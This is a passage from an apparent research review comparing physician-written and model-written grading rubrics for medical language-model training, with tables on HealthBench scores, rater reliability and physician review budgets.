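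Two annotators independently wrote criteria for the human rubrics, and a senior reviewer combined them, keeping only those with consensus. The 27-point gap is therefore between one model and a small human consensus, rather than a single human author. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Some models did worse than chance without a rubric, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary prompts.

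In one example, a user asked how much 120,000 would produce in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written one checked the arithmetic, so the grader preferred an answer that assumed 3%. A medical rubric with the same fault would reward a precise dose for a patient whose weight and kidney function were unknown.

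*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics for HealthBench questions also lack the clinical detail of human-written ones. This may matter less in training than the 27-point gap suggests. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations with several kinds of reward, then tested it on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
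| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Overall mark, based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall mark, without a reference answer | 23.9% |

The model-written rubrics did just as well as the human-written ones when the model could see a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference is probably noise, since Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% for another run with the same kind of rubrics. The test should even have favoured the human-written rubrics, because its criteria came from the same group of physicians. A physician who writes one good answer may therefore give a model much of what it needs to write the criteria.

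### ConRub-Med: keeping what three models propose

Zhu and colleagues tried to improve model-written criteria by requiring agreement among models. For each prompt, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 independently propose 20 to 30 criteria each. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, screens out medical errors and contradictions and groups criteria that make the same point. The method keeps only groups that include criteria from all three models, up to ten per prompt.

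This reduces 60 to 90 proposed criteria to an average of 9.5 per prompt. Zhu and colleagues add the two fixed criteria on factual correctness and appropriateness.

To measure the effect of agreement, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same prompts with criteria from each source.

| Source of criteria | HealthBench-Hard | Average of six medical tests | IFEval (obeying explicit instructions) |
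|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.6 | 48.9 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 47.5 | 80.6 |
| All three in agreement | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |

The unanimous criteria beat the best single source by 6.7 points on HealthBench-Hard, but by only 0.3 points on average across all six medical tests. Several of the other tests have fixed answer choices, so the benefit seems to be mostly in the open-ended answers that rubrics are meant to grade.

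Agreement may not fully explain the unanimous criteria's better results. Only these criteria appear to have gone through DeepSeek's review, which could have improved them even without a vote. They also left slightly fewer groups of answers tied (4.8%, compared with 5.9% to 9.2% for the single sources), so the model could learn from more of the prompts.

The fall in IFEval is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues later added penalties for wrong statements and a second judge to break ties, which raised HealthBench-Hard to 39.0 and IFEval to 74.7. Nearly all the IFEval recovery came with the tie-breaking, although it changed the training signal for only 90 of 15,456 groups of answers. Such a large effect from so few groups suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the 6.7-point gain could also be luck.

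### Agreement among models and among physicians

Three language models are less independent than three physicians. Developers train models on many of the same websites and textbooks, and sometimes on other models' output. If an outdated dose appears in enough of that text, all three may repeat it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their models may share errors.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each model has a probability $p$ of proposing a particular mistake. With probability $s$, the three rely on the same source and all make the same choice. Otherwise, they choose independently. The chance that the mistake gets unanimous support is

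$$P = s\,p + (1-s)\,p^3$$

If $p$ is 10% and the models are fully independent, only 0.1% of such mistakes survive. If they rely on the same source 30% of the time, 3.1% survive, about 30 times as many. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because the first term would stay the same.

Physicians share textbooks and habits too, and the panellists in the Asian psychosis survey had even attended the same training programme. But organisers can recruit physicians from different countries and specialties, who have each treated patients the others never saw. Their experience, such as watching a treatment fail, gives them evidence that may not be in the textbooks.

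Physicians on a panel rate whether a criterion is right or important, whereas ConRub-Med keeps a criterion only if all three models include it in their lists. That rule favours points that come up often in medical writing. If each model independently has a 50% chance of listing a less obvious point, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, all three will list it only 12.5% of the time. On a Delphi panel, one member can suggest the point in a comment and the others can endorse it in the next round.

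Nor can the small expert study of ConRub-Med's criteria show that agreement removes medical mistakes, because the single-model criteria contained hardly any.

### Criteria from published guidelines

A developer can also reuse a consensus that others have already reached. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for a lung cancer benchmark used to test models, not train them. It started with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guideline on non-small cell lung cancer and followed its references, and the references in those papers, to a depth of three steps.

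An AI agent then restated each question in terms of the patient group, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It looked for an answer in guidelines first, then in systematic reviews, trials and weaker studies. It wrote criteria based on what it found and cited a source for each. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, with an average of about 12 per question for good content and 7 for errors. Any critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, reduces the score to zero.

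At that density, about 35 guidelines would supply as many criteria as ConRub-Med has, without a new panel. Someone would still need to check that the agent had read the guidelines correctly. Five senior clinicians agreed with 90% of the automated marks (kappa 0.77), but that agreement doesn't replace this check, because a grader can correctly apply a criterion that is itself wrong.

Guidelines also leave out many of the hardest cases. Chen and colleagues generated patient cases and sorted them by how far the evidence supported a decision. They discarded the unsupported cases, and only seven of the 92 final questions concern partly supported decisions. One partly supported case is a small, hazy lung nodule in a woman in her second trimester, for which no guideline gives direct advice.

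Models did worst on these questions. GPT-5 scored 0.68 on decisions that the evidence fully supported and 0.45 on those it partly supported, where the other four models scored below 0.35. Seven questions are too few for a precise comparison. Still, a developer who used only guideline criteria would have the least training material where it seems to be needed most, which is also where a new panel would add the most.

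### Repeated and isolated errors

If a guideline's advice is out of date, every criterion based on it repeats the mistake. The damage a wrong criterion does in training depends largely on how often its mistake is repeated.

If ConRub-Med's fixed criterion on appropriateness wrongly required every answer to recommend a doctor's visit, it would reward that advice on all 5,166 prompts, and the model would probably learn to send everyone to a doctor. By contrast, the HealthBench criterion that rewarded skipping doses of sertraline applied to one conversation. It could teach a model something dangerous about sertraline, but it would hardly affect answers on unrelated topics such as rashes.

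Isolated errors can also partly cancel out if they affect the same general habit. Some physicians recommend a doctor's visit too readily and others not readily enough. If $n$ wrong criteria each push this habit up or down by one unit, with both directions equally likely, the typical size of the combined push is

$$\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two pushes, which is 0 if the authors' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same one.

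| Correlation between mistakes | Combined push from 1,000 wrong criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 318 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 more than triples the combined push. Even then, the push is far below the 5,166 units from one wrong criterion on every ConRub-Med prompt. But cancellation helps only with general habits, because a wrong dose for one drug doesn't correct a wrong dose for another.

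Criteria for separate prompts can also share faults. GPT-4o wrote all 155,000 criteria for Gunjal and colleagues, so it was in effect a single author. If 10% of its rubrics had required unnecessary follow-up care, about 2,000 prompts would have the same fault. If one of HealthBench's 262 physicians had made that error at the same rate, it would affect about two conversations. ConRub-Med's vote can remove faults peculiar to one model, but not those that all three share.

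A wrong criterion can have a large effect on GRPO training even if it is worth few points. Suppose a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria, one of them wrong. All eight answers to a prompt meet the 11 sound criteria, and four also meet the wrong one. Those four get a reward of 1 and the others get 11/12, a difference of only 0.08. But GRPO divides each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also small, so the advantages are about +0.94 and −0.94. They would be the same if the wrong criterion were worth half the points.

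A wrong criterion can therefore gain influence as the model learns to meet the sound ones during training. Developers could find mistakes by having physicians first review the criteria that still separate the model's answers late in training, which is a much shorter list than the full set.

When prompts share criteria, correcting a mistake once fixes it for every prompt. Finding 1,000 isolated mistakes among 50,000 prompt-specific criteria takes far more reading, although each mistake does less harm.

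### Physician consensus as a reward

None of these experiments compares a physician panel's criteria with a single physician's as rewards on the same prompts. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training on HealthBench's consensus subset, whose criteria it calls "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters", but HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases they marked with those criteria. The reward came from the project's own criteria, so the run didn't directly test the physicians' consensus.

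Lyu and colleagues first had three physicians choose the better of two answers to each question, and the three were unanimous on 55% of the questions. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to fit the majority's choice. One physician suggested changes, another checked them, and the rubric was revised until both agreed. About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, and the rest took two or three rounds.

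Lyu and colleagues also grouped similar criteria from the revised rubrics and worked with physicians until they agreed on 119 general principles. GPT-5.1 then turned the principles relevant to each question into specific criteria. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model performed after training on each kind of rubric. The last column gives results from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

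| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Model drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts after physicians' revision | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Criteria based on the 119 principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| The same method with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement on HealthBench-Hard came from the model's drafts. The physicians' revisions added 4.1 points on the full benchmark but only 1.7 on the hard subset, and the safety score fell by 3.6. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Lyu and colleagues report only one score for each version. The drafts had already benefited from the physicians' choices between answers, so the comparison leaves out part of what physicians contributed.

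The principles did about as well as the revised rubrics on the same questions and could be extended to new questions without more physician review. But they came from rubrics that two physicians had already approved, and a model wrote the final criteria. The result is encouraging for reuse but doesn't show what a panel adds to one physician's work.

The 111 physicians worked 632 hours, or 5.4 minutes per question. At $24 an hour, the total cost was $15,173, which is surprisingly low. In those 5.4 minutes, three physicians compared the answers and two went through an average of 1.34 rounds of revision. That leaves less than a minute for each reading of a question, its answers and often a rubric of up to 20 criteria. Either the 632 hours leave out some of the work or the reviews were very quick, in which case more careful revision might have helped the model more.

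A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on one physician's rubrics and once on those rubrics after a panel had revised them. Physicians would then compare the two models' answers blind, because a HealthBench score could favour the model trained on rubrics more like HealthBench's own. Each version would also need several training runs, since a difference as small as 1.7 points could easily be luck in a single run. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* averages its training results over five runs, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

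## The same criteria under three levels of review: a worked budget

Until someone runs that comparison, a developer can at least work out what each level of review would cost. The table lists the main cases so far.

| Case | Physicians per item | Rounds | Physician-minutes per item | Calendar time | Items | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND/UCLA panel | 9 | 2 | 10–18 | At least 6 months | 1,000 | Kappa of 0.51–0.52 between panels on inappropriate use |
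| Delphi survey on psychosis | 21–28 | 3 | 8–11 in the first round (estimate) | Not reported | 219 | An earlier panel had rejected or never seen 49 of the 128 accepted items |
| HealthBench, shared criteria | Several | Not reported | Not reported | 11 months (whole project) | 34 | Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases when marking answers |
| HealthBench, conversation-specific criteria | 1 | 1 | Not reported | 11 months (whole project) | About 48,528 | No physician grades |
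| Japanese adaptation of HealthBench | 2 reviewers | 1 | 2.4 (planned) | Not reported | 1,022 | Both reviewers approved 93.6% |
| ClinConsensus | 1 author and at least 1 reviewer | Up to 3 revisions | 28–32, including writing | Not reported | 75,000 | Macro F1 of 0.77 between groups of physicians |
| HealthBench Professional | 3 | 1 | Not reported | Not reported | 1,135 | Guidelines support 89% of the clinical criteria |
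| *PanCanBench* | 3 | 1 | Not reported | Not reported | 3,130 | Kappa of 0.52 between two physicians marking answers |
| *ClinAlign* | 5 | 1–3 | 0.3–0.8 | Not reported | 49,000–141,000 | 1.7 points more on HealthBench-Hard than with unrevised drafts |

Readers cannot use the last column to rank the methods, because its rows measure different things. The times are not directly comparable either, since only the ClinConsensus figure includes time spent writing.

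### Three ways to review 48,562 criteria

A fairer comparison starts with HealthBench's 48,562 criteria already written. One physician other than the author could read each criterion, three physicians could read it and vote, or a nine-member RAND/UCLA panel could rate it twice. A panel can rate about 2,000 items at most, so the third option needs 25 panels, or 225 seats in total.

At the RAND manual's speed of 150 to 200 items an hour, a reviewer would have three or four minutes to read a HealthBench conversation and judge its ten or so criteria. One minute per criterion is more realistic and close to what each Japanese reviewer was supposed to spend.

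| Physician-hours | One second reader | Three reviewers | 25 panels of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings at the manual's speed | 240–320 | 730–970 | 2,190–2,910 |
| Reading the evidence (5–10 hours each) | – | – | 1,130–2,250 |
| Two-day meetings | – | – | 3,600 |
| **Total at the manual's speed** | 240–320 | 730–970 | 6,900–8,800 |
| **Total at one minute per criterion** | 810 | 2,430 | 15,700–16,800 |

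The last total for the panels is based on two minutes per criterion, one for the first rating and one for discussion and re-rating. At that pace, the meetings would last four days instead of two, and each panellist would work 70 to 75 hours in total.

At the $24 an hour reported for *ClinAlign*, the second reader would cost about $19,000 and the panels about $380,000 to $400,000. At the $120 an hour in the advertisement for radiologists, the second reader would cost $97,000 and the panels about $2 million.

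The panels also need 25 literature reviews, which would cost between $550,000 and $5.9 million at the prices early US guideline panels paid. Researchers in the comparison with AI needed 84 hours per review. At that rate, the 25 reviews would take 2,100 hours, though AI could now do much of that work.

Each of these options adds review time to the time spent writing the criteria. HealthBench's writing time is unknown, but at six minutes per criterion, writing would take about 4,900 physician-hours. A second reader would add 17% to that and three reviewers would add 50%, while the panels would take more than three times as long as the writing. If writing took only two minutes per criterion, the second reader would add 50%. When reviewers reject a criterion that the rubric still needs, the developer must also pay an author to replace it.

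### Limits other than physician-hours

The 25-panel figure assumes that the same nine people can take any 2,000 criteria, whatever the specialty. A developer would want to sort the criteria by specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model do this for 3,667 HealthBench conversations. It assigned 20.8% to family medicine, 20.5% to internal medicine and 11.5% to emergency medicine, and spread the rest over 23 other specialties. If the criteria are distributed the same way, the three largest specialties need about 13 panels and the others need at least one each, for a total of at least 36 panels and 324 seats.

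Even sorted by specialty, the items would not be closely related. A family medicine panel would have about 200 conversations on subjects from rashes to back pain, and one literature review could not cover them all.

Recruiting physicians could be harder than paying for their hours. HealthBench had 262 physicians, and the panels would need nearly that many more if authors did not judge their own work. Each panellist would also have to be free for the same four days as eight colleagues. Second readers can work whenever they like, so 20 of them, each working ten hours a week, would finish in about four weeks. Sixty reviewers could complete three readings in the same time.

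All 25 panels could run at once, but only with enough staff and moderators. If the staff could manage five panels at a time, each lasting six months, the project would take two and a half years, and some of the first criteria might be out of date before the last panel met.

### What additional raters contribute

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much more reliable a rating becomes when several people's ratings are averaged. Psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910:

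$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater, $k$ is the number of raters and $R_k$ is the reliability of their average. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters' individual errors. Averaging $k$ independent ratings leaves the differences between items unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$.

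Borgohain and Mariathas cite a reliability of 0.43 between clinicians who rated language models' answers. The middle column below applies the formula to that figure as a stand-in, because no equivalent figure is available for physicians who rate criteria.

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Share due to real differences if raters also have a common error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
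| 3 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The second rater adds 0.17 and the third adds 0.09. The next six together add 0.18, an average of 0.03 each, so most of the gain comes from the second and third raters.

The formula assumes that the raters are equally accurate, make independent errors and have their ratings averaged. A RAND/UCLA panel breaks the independence assumption because its members talk before they rate again, and a keep-or-delete vote is not an average. Single-rater reliability will also be low, even with careful raters, if nearly all the criteria are sound, because there are few real differences to detect. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, nine physicians would reach only 0.69, the level that three reach in the table.

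More raters cannot correct an error that they all share. The last column of the table assumes that 0.10 of the original 0.43 comes from a common mistake, such as a dose limit that every rater learned before it changed. The formula counts this error as reliable variation because the raters agree on it. With nine raters, the calculated reliability is 0.87, but only 0.67 of the variation reflects real differences between good and bad criteria. With unlimited raters, that share would not rise above 0.77. Checking the criteria against an up-to-date drug label would do more to correct this mistake than adding nine more physicians with the same training.

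### More items or more raters?

Researchers who build test sets face a similar choice between collecting one judgement on many items and several judgements on fewer. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies this choice for binary classifiers, programs that answer yes-or-no questions, when the human labels used to score them are sometimes wrong. It proves that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the highest chance of identifying the better of two classifiers.

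Suppose each physician labels an item correctly 80% of the time. The majority of three is then correct 89.6% of the time. Wrong labels shrink the better classifier's measured lead to 60% of its true size with one label per item and 79% with a majority of three, so taking three labels makes the measured lead 1.32 times as large. Labelling three times as many items once each costs the same and reduces the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, which helps more. Three labels never increase the measured lead by more than a factor of 1.5, however unreliable the labellers are.

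This comparison is approximate, and the full proof uses a more exact method. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy and budget by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

They make an exception when items take a lot of time or money to produce, as rubric criteria often do. By the approximation above, three labels per item are better at 80% accuracy once an item takes more than about 1.7 times as long to produce as a label. A criterion that takes six minutes to write and one minute to mark is well past that point. A budget of 63 minutes covers nine criteria with one mark each or seven with three marks each, and the seven would identify the better model more often. One mark per criterion is still best when the criteria already exist and the developer only needs more answers marked.

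*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also supports spreading the judgements across more documents. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. The study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test large panels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used seven datasets and reached the opposite conclusion, that for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible.

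The choice of measure explains much of this conflict. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated two models, one that answered as the human raters did and one with random noise added, to find the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart. The "accuracy" measure compares each model's most common answer with the raters', while "total variation" compares the full spread of answers.

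| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job-related posts, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job-related posts, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

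A developer who only needs the majority's verdict usually does best with one or two raters per item. Learning whether physicians split 60–40 or 90–10 takes many more raters per item, and the designs in the last column would use only one to eight items. Those designs work in a simulation where every item comes from the same statistical pattern, but eight health questions could not represent medicine.

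These simulations also treat each rating as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks which raters judged which items. In the dataset of toxic comments, the same people had rated batches of 20. When the simulation kept those groups together, the number of ratings needed to separate the models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, though one rating per comment was still best. For the chatbot conversations, the best number of raters for accuracy was 40, compared with one in the earlier simulation. It was 40 whether or not the simulation tracked individual raters, so the result depends heavily on how researchers simulate the data.

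In the budget above, each of the twenty people serving as second readers would judge about 2,400 criteria, so one reader's habit could affect thousands of decisions. The developer could reduce this risk at no extra cost by dividing each author's criteria among several readers, then comparing how often each reader objects.

### From test sets to training rewards

The reason to collect more items is different for training, where a model can learn something new from each one. In earlier research summarised by Dorner and Hardt, repeated labels worked better for some simple decision-tree models when the labels were very noisy, but new examples worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic levels of error.

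The best mix of labels also depends on the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned models on five yes-or-no tasks, with accurate labels priced at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only accurate labels worked best above that. At that point, the budget covered enough accurate examples to bring the model close to its best possible performance.

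Those tasks each taught one narrow skill, whereas the *ClinAlign* model was still improving as the number of medical questions approached 20,000. So the fact that rubric training sets are much larger than 1,000 criteria doesn't necessarily favour quality.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares combining several people's labels into one verdict with training on the separate labels. In its theoretical analysis, combining them is robust, but a model can learn faster from the separate labels if it can represent how people produced them. For a rubric, this could mean giving a disputed criterion fewer points instead of simply keeping or dropping it. If seven of nine physicians would keep a 10-point criterion, for example, it could be worth 7 or 8 points.

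All this research concerns labels, whose errors partly cancel out, whereas a wrong criterion keeps pushing training in one direction. This matters because Dorner and Hardt's theorem can fail when label errors favour the worse classifier, for instance because it was trained on part of the test set. Training on a rubric creates a similar problem, because a model that has learned to satisfy a faulty criterion will outscore a better model that has not, and adding more prompts with the same fault will not reverse the ranking. The theorem is therefore good guidance for checking a model grader against physicians, but it does not show that a single reading of each criterion is enough for training.

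### Where to spend review time

Since no fixed number of reviewers suits every criterion, a developer could rank possible reviews by their expected benefit per minute:

$$V = \frac{u\,h\,d}{t}$$

Here $u$ is the number of prompts that use the criterion, $h$ is the harm a faulty version could do on each prompt, and $d$ is the chance that the review would find and correct a fault. Their product is the harm the review is expected to prevent, and $t$ is the number of physician-minutes the review takes. The developer starts with the highest $V$ and works down until the budget runs out.

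The variable $d$ represents expected disagreement. If any two physicians would give the same verdict on a criterion, another reader is unlikely to change it, but if they would often differ, the author's version is less likely to be the one most physicians would choose.

The value of $d$ is hard to estimate from a criterion's wording. In Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis, physicians disagreed more on criteria that called for more value judgements, but this difference explained very little of the variation in disagreement. A developer would do better to have two physicians review a few hundred criteria of each type and count the corrections.

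Reuse is much easier to measure, and it can make a panel affordable. Zheng and colleagues report that about 60% of the criteria in ClinConsensus appear in no more than 20 of the 2,500 cases. If that 60% is a share of all 75,000 instances, the remaining 30,000 come from criteria that each appear in at least 21 cases. There can be at most about 1,430 such criteria, few enough for a single RAND/UCLA panel.

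Two criteria show how the rule works. One requires an answer to refer the user for emergency care and is used in 237 conversations, the average for HealthBench's shared criteria. The other gives the maximum dose of paracetamol for one patient. A mistake in either could be fatal, so both score 10 out of 10 for harm. Suppose a second reader has a 5% chance of correcting a fault in each, and a panel then has a 5% chance of correcting a fault the reader missed.

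| Review | Uses | Harm | Chance of correction | Physician-minutes | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency criterion, second reader | 237 | 10 | 5% | 5 | 23.7 |
| Emergency criterion, nine-member panel | 237 | 10 | 5% | 212 | 0.56 |
| Dose limit, second reader | 1 | 10 | 5% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Dose limit, nine-member panel | 1 | 10 | 5% | 20 | 0.025 |

The 212 minutes for the emergency criterion are its share of a one-day panel on all 34 shared criteria. Even so, the panel prevents more than five times as much harm per minute as a second reader who checks the dose. The panel on the emergency criterion remains the better use of time unless the dose limit is more than five times as likely as the emergency criterion to contain a fault. For the dose limit, a panel is the worst use of time, because one reader can check the limit against the drug label.

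The panel should spend its time on how to apply the emergency criterion. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of HealthBench's emergency referral cases, slightly more than the overall rate. Several items in Zheng and colleagues' bank of general criteria could help make the requirement more precise. One requires the warning symptoms at the beginning of the answer, another requires urgent wording such as "call 120" (China's ambulance number), and a third rules out sending people to a doctor for minor symptoms that will pass. The panel could test different wordings on real answers and keep the one that physicians mark most consistently.

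The Oxford researchers' planted errors suggested that a missing dose criterion may be a bigger problem than a mistaken one. The second reader should therefore also look for doses that the rubric fails to mention, which could raise $d$ well above 5%. Checking one single-use criterion, such as a dose limit, prevents little harm, but checking 5,000 would prevent about 20 times as much as the panel's review of the emergency criterion and would take about 420 physician-hours.

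Applying the rule to all of HealthBench leads to a mixture of the three levels. A one-day panel on the 34 shared criteria would take about 120 physician-hours, and a second reader for the rest would take 810. If that reader objected to 5% of the criteria, two more physicians could each spend five minutes on each of the roughly 2,400 disputed ones, adding 400 hours. The total would be about 1,330 hours, roughly half the time needed for three reviewers for every criterion and less than a tenth of the time needed for the panels. Each additional percentage point of objections would add about 80 hours.
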